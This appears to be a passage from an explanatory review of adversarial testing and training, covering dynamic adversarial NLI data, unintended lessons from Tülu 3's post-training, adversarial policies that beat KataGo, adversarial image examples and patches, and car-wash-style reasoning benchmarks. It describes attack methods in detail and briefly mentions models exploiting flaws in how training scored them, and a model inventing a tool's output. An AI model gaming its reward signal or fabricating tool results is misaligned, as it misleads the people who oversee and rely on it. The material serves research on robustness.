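In a single round, writers can find only the weaknesses of one model. If the developer retrains the model after each round, the writers have to look for new weaknesses, and after many rounds their examples might cover most of what makes a task hard. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this idea over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021).

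The researchers made so many rounds feasible by limiting the task to ten paragraphs from old books on Project Gutenberg, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the early life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements about a paragraph, and the model had to say whether each statement followed from it. The model was a version of RoBERTa already trained on three large collections of such problems.

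The researchers collected three sets of data in parallel, with different workers for each.

- In the dynamic condition, writers saw the current model's answers and earned a bonus for fooling it. After every round, the researchers trained the model further on everything collected so far.
- In the static condition, writers had the same incentive but faced the original model throughout.
- In the control condition, writers saw no model.

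Each condition produced 550 statements per round, for a total of 11,000 per condition. At least three other workers checked every statement, and about 7,000 per condition were kept. Statements in the dynamic condition became more inventive. In the last round, one writer working without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", while a writer facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which the model got wrong. The updated model became harder to fool over the rounds, but writers' success rate against the static model stayed about the same.

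The main test was independent of all three conditions. Three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model, and dropped 21 because too few workers agreed with the intended answer. For each condition and round, the team then trained a model on all of that condition's data up to that round, repeating the training with five random seeds to account for chance variation.

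The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate over the first four rounds, then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on static data scored in between, and the differences among all three were statistically significant. People were 93.2% accurate.

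This is good evidence that fixing some failures can prevent others, because the people who wrote the test were not trying to reproduce the failures in the training data. The number of examples doesn't explain the benefit, since the dynamic set was the smallest by a small margin. A different model, ALBERT, also benefited, though less, even though no writer had tried to fool it. It reached 85.8% with the dynamic data and 83.1% with the ordinary data, which means it made about 16% fewer errors with the dynamic data.

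This may be because the dynamic statements were longer, more varied in wording and less similar to one another, and contained fewer shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the statements, without the paragraphs, could guess 75.4% of the answers in the ordinary data but 69.7% in the dynamic data. Each dynamic example cost about twice as much, so a fair comparison on the same budget would use twice as many ordinary examples. Wallace and colleagues think the dynamic data would still give better results because adding ordinary data had stopped helping much, but they didn't collect the extra examples to check.

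The benefit did not extend to other texts. On two outside tests of the same task, models from all three conditions performed about the same as each other and the original model. One of these tests, HANS, targets models that judge a statement by how many words it shares with the text. The dynamic data had weakened that cue, but models trained on it did no better on HANS.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Ordinary data also gave better results in the first round of the later study. Neither study found that training on failures generally improved performance on outside datasets. In the earlier study it made performance on them worse, perhaps because the models trained on a skewed set of failures from a single round, while the later study started from a model that had already been trained on a lot of ordinary data.

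The experiments probably differ most in how thoroughly their examples covered the task. By the end, the dynamic condition had nearly 700 examples per paragraph. The single-round experiment had only about three training questions per passage that had fooled BERT, and its tests covered different subjects, biomedicine and news. Twenty rounds improved a model's performance on ten paragraphs but did not bring it to human level. Nobody knows how many rounds a chatbot would need, since its users can ask about anything.

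### Fixes that spread too far

The main worry in the experiments so far was that a fix would do too little, but in current language models a fix can also teach the model more than intended. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer turns it into an assistant through post-training. This uses many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour or correct one fault. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental features of these datasets.

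Chatbots tend to go along with false assumptions, so the post-training data for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, includes about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge them. Roughly 250 of these ask about inventions that the named person didn't make, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject such questions. But it also denied a real invention, replying that Benjamin Franklin "did not invent the lightning rod" when asked when he invented it.

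The researchers then trained models with different numbers of these examples. Training on more false-invention questions led models to deny more true inventions. Models made this mistake less often when the researchers removed those questions or added questions about true inventions with correct answers. Removing the whole set of 11,000 prompts also reduced wrongful denials, so examples in other formats had contributed. In that comparison, models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time, whichever data they trained on.

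That last figure is important because a developer testing this fix in the obvious way, on new false inventions, would have seen it generalise very well. The error appears only on variants with the opposite answer. Other accidental lessons in Tülu 3 had the same character:

- Its training data included a few refusals to give details of the iPhone 13, apparently to teach it to protect confidential information. The model went on to refuse all sorts of harmless questions about the phone, which had been on sale for years.
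- About 220 examples told the model that Ai2 had made it. It sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.
- In one mathematics dataset, many questions used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many answers used a Python tool that Tülu 3 couldn't actually run. Adding LaTeX to unrelated problems, without changing their meaning, made the model use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, because it invented the tool's output.

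Further training doesn't reliably remove these habits. The LaTeX effect survived a later stage that rewarded Tülu 3 for right answers to mathematics problems. The researchers also followed three other habits through the later stages of training, and each stage strengthened some and weakened others in ways they couldn't predict.

Commercial models from late 2025 had similar faults. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Its answers depended heavily on the wording. In 20 attempts at each version, it answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7, correct?". Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data, so they can only guess at the cause, but one possibility is that training made the model too ready to contradict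 users.

To find more cases, Murray and colleagues built a program that writes prompts, scores the replies for a chosen fault and concentrates on the kinds of prompt that produce it. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user in 52% of its 75 final results, compared with 9% of 75 for the larger Opus 4.5. These percentages come from a search for failures, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see one. Many of the failures recurred when the prompts were reworded. Failures became much rarer when the researchers gave the Claude models the long set of standing instructions that Anthropic uses in its own products, which suggests that tests without those instructions overstate the problem for people using the app.

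Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. Murray and colleagues compare their results with *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., 2026), in which models trained on corrupted data behaved badly well beyond what that data covered. They add that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) observed the effect under more natural conditions, when models learned to exploit flaws in how a realistic training process scored them. Although neither experiment was an attempt to fix a failure, both are a reason to check a patched model on tasks unrelated to the patch. The image and reading experiments did this only in part.

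### What decides where a fix spreads

Most of these results can be explained if training on new examples changes a network's behaviour on inputs that share whatever distinguishes those examples from the rest of the training data. This may not be the feature the developer had in mind. BiDAF's distractors were always in the last sentence, so the fix worked only for distractors in that position. Tülu 3's invention questions nearly all had the same form and the same kind of answer, so the fix affected other questions of that form, even where that kind of answer was wrong. Whether a fix looks too narrow or too broad therefore depends on which variants someone tests.

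If this explanation is right, examples should work better when they vary in everything except the feature that decides the answer. The 20-round experiment came closest to this, because the people writing its examples had to abandon each trick once the model learned to handle it. But examples that seem varied to people may not vary in the ways that matter. The networks trained on eight kinds of picture still failed on a type of noise that looked like one they had trained on. None of these experiments separately varied the number of rounds, the diversity of the examples and the breadth of the task, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

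The evidence for adding counterexamples is better. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93% of the training answers to such problems. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the data, the trained models never used it. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, the models used it more often if more of the answers contained it. The equivalent for the car wash question would be to pair every example whose answer is "drive" with one whose answer is "walk", like the gift card errand.

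It can be hard to know which counterexamples to add. The choice is fairly obvious for the car wash, but few people would guess that formal vocabulary makes the chatbot Tülu 3 write computer code. Murray and colleagues traced this behavior with a second program, which looks for training answers that resemble a faulty reply and then for what their prompts have in common. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The program needs the training data and a faulty reply to start from, so it can help a developer fix the cause of a failure only after someone has found that failure.

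## Repeated attack and defence in Go and image recognition

Murray and colleagues used a program to search for a chatbot's failures. Researchers in the board game Go and image recognition have gone further by fixing the failures a search finds and then searching again. The attacker is adaptive, meaning it can change its methods to get around the latest fix.

An ordinary test and an adaptive attacker measure different things:

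- The average case is the mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over inputs x that arrive with the frequencies p(x).
- The worst case is the largest ℓ(f(x), y) for any input x that the attacker can produce.

The worst case does not depend on the frequencies p(x), so an input counts in full even if nobody would come across it by accident. A search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure it found. When an attack fails, the system may be robust, or the attacker may not have searched well enough.

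### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then tries sequences of moves and uses the network to judge where they lead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so one might expect it to have found and fixed its weaknesses.

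The researchers trained a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. While planning, it could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's parameters. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

The first opponent the researchers trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The opponent then passed too, ending the game while the opponent was ahead on points under the rules in KataGo's settings. The researchers fixed this with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The opponent then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. This fix generalised fully because the rule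 prevents the losing pass however the opponent sets it up.

When the researchers trained an opponent against the patched program, the opponent learned a different attack, called the cyclic attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the opponent places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

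With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97% of 1,000 games to this opponent. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Amateurs beat the opponent at Go. It beats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

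### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's practice games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He added more positions as players found variations of the attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the patched networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

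The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on a position with a complete ring and on the same position with one stone of the ring removed. A few groups of units, all in the same layer, responded very differently to the two. Wu's training had changed the network's activity most in those units, and in a similar way to removing the stone. This suggests that the training acted on the right part of the network, but not thoroughly enough to cover rings of other shapes.

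*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a longer course of this training would protect against attack, along with two other defences. After a year of the training, the December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original opponent. Training that opponent further against this version raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. The opponent's new strategy differed only slightly from its original one.

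A second opponent, trained from an early version of the original, found an attack that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rules forbid it from doing so immediately because that would repeat an earlier board position, and the delay saves one of the opponent's doomed groups. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The opponent won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

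Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, one cyclic opponent's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic opponent, which makes KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. This opponent won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

These weaknesses probably existed before the patches. The opponent that builds larger rings also beats KataGo networks from before the February patch, and Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too. Attackers had no need to look for these weaknesses while an easier attack worked.

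### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu relied on people to collect positions, and only a tiny share of KataGo's training games used those positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and made it more intensive. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest opponent, then trained the opponent until it could win again or the computing budget ran out. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the opponent and the rest against itself.

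Each new version of KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the opponent it had trained against, and it also beat the earlier opponents. But the ninth opponent, which trained against the final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

The researchers also trained an opponent that had not taken part in the nine rounds, as an outside attacker would. This opponent also captured a ring, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took under 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo.

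A person who understands one of these attacks can stop nearly all of them, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. People can therefore treat the attacks as a single type of failure, but each fix to KataGo covered only some sizes and shapes of ring. The theoretical case for optimism was that many failures may share a cause. These attacks apparently do, but nine rounds of training on examples did not remove that cause.

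Nine rounds may have been too few. Fixing KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while training the opponents took 5,114. Because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, the final KataGo had trained on only a narrow range of examples. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation.

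The defence also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66% of its games to the unpatched network it had started from.

### Replacing the network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues addressed a possible cause of the failure by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

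The transformer-based Go program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to a cyclic opponent trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, which had not been trained against a transformer and plays too badly to win in ordinary play.

The convolutional design therefore does not fully explain the weakness, although a deeper transformer might do better. The researchers now suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a flawed way of evaluating groups of stones, because its opponent shares the flaw and never exploits it.

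### What the defences gained

The table gives the results of attacks that researchers designed for each network. The last column compares the computation used to train the opponent, including that used for any earlier opponent it was built from, with the computation used to train the network it attacked.

| Network under attack | Opponent | Opponent's win rate (visits by the network) | Opponent's computation |
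|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth opponent | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
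| After nine rounds | Outside opponent | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The figure in the first row is 10%, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of the computation needed to train KataGo. The figure in the last row is 467% because the transformer was trained only briefly. Adapting the old opponent to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

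The defences helped. Every old attack the researchers retested did much worse after a patch aimed at it, and no new attack on KataGo won as reliably at 4,096 visits as the original had. After the nine rounds, the outside opponent's progress stalled, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second outside opponent won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. The ninth opponent's results show that the final KataGo still had weaknesses at high search, but attackers who had not followed the whole contest failed to find them.

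*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, concludes that new attacks need more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That depends on where the attacker starts. Training the original opponent from scratch took 2,223 GPU-days. Adapting it to the May 2023 network took another 1,155, but adapting the result to the May 2024 network took only 293 more. An attacker who already has an earlier opponent may therefore need little extra computation for the next attack, even though the total computation used to produce it has risen.

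KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. In July 2026, volunteers were still contributing about 133,000 training games a week to its public training run, which had produced a new strongest network in April. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has also released significantly stronger networks based on transformers. The official ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which uses a ring-building strategy, so they don't measure whether the newer networks can withstand cyclic attacks. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that they can.

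### Ordinary games

These win rates show how often KataGo loses to opponents that target its weaknesses, not how often it blunders in ordinary play. KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have used it to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary game in a million leads to a ring that KataGo misjudges. Fixing the problem would change the result of at most one ordinary game in a million, but without the fix, an opponent that builds such rings on purpose could win almost every time.

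An attacker's high win rate doesn't mean that a program has many weaknesses, because the attacker needs only one that it can reach reliably. Each successful attack shows that the last fix left at least one weakness, but not how many. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patches did reduce the number of weaknesses. One opponent trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which may mean that little else worked.

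The difference between the average and the worst case can shrink once people know about an attack. Before 2022, players had no particular reason to build rings against KataGo. Now anyone who wants to beat a Go bot can learn how, so the failure itself may cause a distribution shift in which positions that used to be very rare become common in games against bots.

The worst case matters when somebody wants the system to fail. For a player using KataGo to analyse a finished game, its record in ordinary positions is a better guide than its worst failures. Safeguards on language models, however, do face determined opponents, and Tseng and colleagues list language models among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs.

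### Small changes to pictures

Image classifiers have a longer history of attack and defence. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

An attacker with access to the network can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss. The attacker then changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this several times. The total change to any pixel is limited to ε so that the picture still looks the same.

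Adversarial training builds this attack into the training process. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described it in 2017 as a min–max problem:

min over θ of the mean over (x, y) of { max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) }, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's parameters, δ is the change to the picture, and δᵢ is the change to pixel i. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most damage, while in the outer part the developer chooses parameters that keep the damage low on average. In practice, the developer alternates between the two steps, attacking a batch of training pictures and then adjusting the network to classify the altered pictures correctly.

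The nine rounds in Go followed the same pattern, but each attack took hundreds of GPU-days. An attack on an image takes a few steps of calculation, so a developer can repeat it throughout training. Adversarial training therefore has a better chance of working in image recognition.

The formula still protects only against changes within the limit. A typical limit is 8/255, so a pixel's brightness may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A sticker breaks this limit because it replaces some pixels completely, though it leaves the rest unchanged.

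### Stickers instead of faint noise

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested whether protection against faint changes carries over to stickers. They made ten square patches, each covering about 5% of the picture and meant to make a network see a particular object, such as a banana or a cup. They designed each patch to fool three older networks at once, adjusting its pixels over 5,000 passes through 20 training pictures. Meanwhile, they rotated and moved the patch at random so that it would work in different positions. They then pasted each patch onto 5,000 new pictures and tested other networks on them.

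The table averages the published results for three networks in each group.

| Networks | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Chose the label the patch was designed to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to design the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% |
| Standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% |
| Methods for handling ordinary image damage | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% |
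| Much more training data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% |

Adversarial training gave partial protection against patches. A patch lowered the accuracy of networks with this training by about 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for networks with standard training, and they almost never gave the answer that the attacker wanted. But they made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so their accuracy with a patch was no better than that of the standard networks. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the protection is weaker against patches than against the faint changes the networks had trained on. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on pictures with fog or low contrast.

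The averages are only a rough guide, because they come from small groups of networks with different designs, all from 2022 or earlier. Any patch would cause some of the loss, because it can cover part of the object.

A fixed set of patches probably understates what an adaptive attacker could do. The three networks used to design the patches lost 45 percentage points, far more than any other group. They are older and weaker, which may explain some of the difference, but patches tailored to the other networks would presumably have done more damage to them. Pintor and colleagues recommend their patches as a quick first check and acknowledge that attacking each network directly would be more accurate.

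They also tested a larger collection of 127 networks with both random patches and the designed patches. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures closely predicted its accuracy with a random patch, but predicted its accuracy with a designed patch less reliably.

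## The car wash question and tests built from it

Researchers had to search for KataGo's weaknesses, but the car wash question began as one user's post on 15 February 2026. Since then, people have asked dozens of models the question, changed the distance to the car wash, added other instructions around it and replaced the errand with one that doesn't need a car.

### One question, 53 models

The first large test appeared four days after the post. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, ran the question through Opper, a service that connects customers to many AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. When each was asked once, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive".

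Wunderlich then ran every model ten times. Five answered "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. Overall, 106 of the 530 answers were right (20%), compared with 21% on the single run. Even ten correct answers in a row can't establish that a model is reliable, because a model that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of doing that.

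Some right answers came from bad reasoning. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still answered "walk".

Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, put the same choice to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose to drive. GPT-5 scored about the same, with seven right answers out of ten. The human figure shows disagreement between people, perhaps because some answered without much thought, while GPT-5's shows that one model gave different answers to the same question.

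Opper sells a remedy for this kind of failure and recommends it at the end of the article. But it also published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

### Reasoning before the answer

Jo develops InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews. The app had once answered "drive" when other systems said "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its prompt caused that answer. The first study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six prompts, with the distance changed to 100 metres.

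- With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference.
- With the adviser role and some facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in her driveway, it was right 6 times.
- With the adviser role and a template that asked for the situation, task, action and result in order, it was right 17 times.
- With the role, the facts and the template, it was right 19 times. Adding further background about the user raised this to 20.

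The template gave the model no new facts about the car, so it must have helped the model use the facts it already had. Jo traces the benefit to the "task" step. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must travel, the rest of its answer builds on that sentence.

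A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the template on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100. With the same template inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

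Jo's explanation is that instructions in the longer prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", push the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, and then recommended driving because the car had to be at the car wash.

That reply came from a separate manual test, however. In the 20 trials that scored zero, no reply identified the requirement at any point, so late reasoning doesn't explain those failures. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which may have left little room for reasoning. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so it doesn't show how much of the 100% was due to the template. It does show that a prompt that fixes a failure in one setting can stop working when a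 developer adds other instructions around it.

### Changing the distance

Both of Jo's studies count right answers to one question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues measured how strongly a model leans towards each answer and how that changes with distance. They used seven models whose parameters are public, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. The score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

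A positive score favours walking. A score of +4.9, for example, means that "walk" is about 130 times as likely as "drive".

The researchers asked about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using several wordings. For comparison, they asked the same about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. If it were only one consideration among others, the car wash curve would have roughly the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

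s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a fixed negative number.

The second description fits better. Across models, the average gap between the curves ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, and their correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The correlation alone isn't very informative, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The distance to the car wash at which each model began to favour driving is clearer evidence.

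| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash | Same for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km | Never |
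| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m | 500 m |

Every model leaned less towards walking when the errand was a car wash, but for six of the seven the effect was too small. Qwen3-32B, for instance, still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. The results were similar for filling a car's tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a generally weak preference for walking, because the model still leaned more towards driving as the distance grew. That is a demanding standard, since a long distance is itself a reason to drive, and a person who fully understood the requirement might also feel surer at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres.

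A better reason for doubt is that the model was right in only one of ten runs of Opper's test, where it had to write an answer. The distance test used different wordings and required a final answer with no reasoning first, so a model's score on one test may not predict its score on the other.

### Other unstated requirements

Li and colleagues also built a broader test of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Of these, 142 pair a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement that overrules it. Most of the rest remove the requirement, vary the strength of the cue, or vary how openly the prompt hints at the requirement. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 14 models, and another language model graded the replies. Two human graders agreed with its grades about 90% of the time.

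The 14 models were right 84.2% of the time on average when a requirement applied, but their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window must be met | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
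| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | The car has a flat tyre, so it can't be driven | 93.3% |

The viral question is therefore one example of a wider weakness. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 was right 60.6% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, so not all current models have this weakness.

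Stronger cues caused more mistakes, as we would expect from the distance test. Across 19 scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. A developer who tests a fix only on a car wash two miles away could easily miss that it fails at 50 metres.

### Removing the requirement

The original question and the gift card errand, where the right answer is to walk, form a paired test. The two questions are nearly identical but have opposite right answers, and they are scored together.

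Li and colleagues score such pairs by selectivity:

S = pA − pR.

Here pA is how often the model chooses the required action when the requirement applies, and pR is how often it chooses that same action after the requirement is removed. If a model recommends driving in nine out of ten answers about the wash and six out of ten about the gift card, its selectivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A model that always recommends driving gets every question about the wash right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always gets both questions right has a selectivity of 1.

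HOB's pairs are too loosely matched for this purpose. In its version of the car wash pair, one prompt mentions a road trip and the other a friend's birthday, so a model might react to something other than the missing requirement. Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs that differ by only a few words. One pair changes "couch", which is far too heavy to carry, to "lamp", which isn't. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version. They settled each batch of questions before testing any model on it. They left out the car wash scenario because it failed these checks even after a rewrite.

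The table gives the July 2026 results for ten models, with seven answers to each question. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios in which an object had to be at the destination.

| Model | Right when the requirement applied (pA) | Applied the requirement when it was absent (pR) | Selectivity (S) | Right when an object had to be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 | 96% |
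| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 | – |

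The ten models applied the requirement when it was absent in 12% to 39% of their answers, compared with 10% for the human raters. Every model made this mistake more often than it missed a requirement that did apply. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first, with a perfect score, on a test containing only questions like the original, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. The human score is probably a little high, because the same ratings decided which pairs entered the test.

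Selectivity weights the two mistakes equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives to buy a gift card can still buy it, but someone who walks to the car wash can't get their car washed. In many pairs, the "wrong" answer to the second question is only less sensible. The high rates of over-application matter mainly because they show that a right answer to the first question is weak evidence of understanding.

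Models also still missed requirements that applied, mostly when an object had to be at the destination. When asked whether someone should walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 got every other kind of requirement right when it applied, so nearly all its misses were like the car wash question.

Stating the requirement fixed most of these misses. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92% to 97% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference.

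### Prompts that only seem to help

Paired tests also give a different result for prompts meant to fix the failure. Li and colleagues told models to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. On HOB, this raised the share of the 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04. The model was hardly any better at identifying requirements, and it applied requirements that were absent about 5 percentage points more often.

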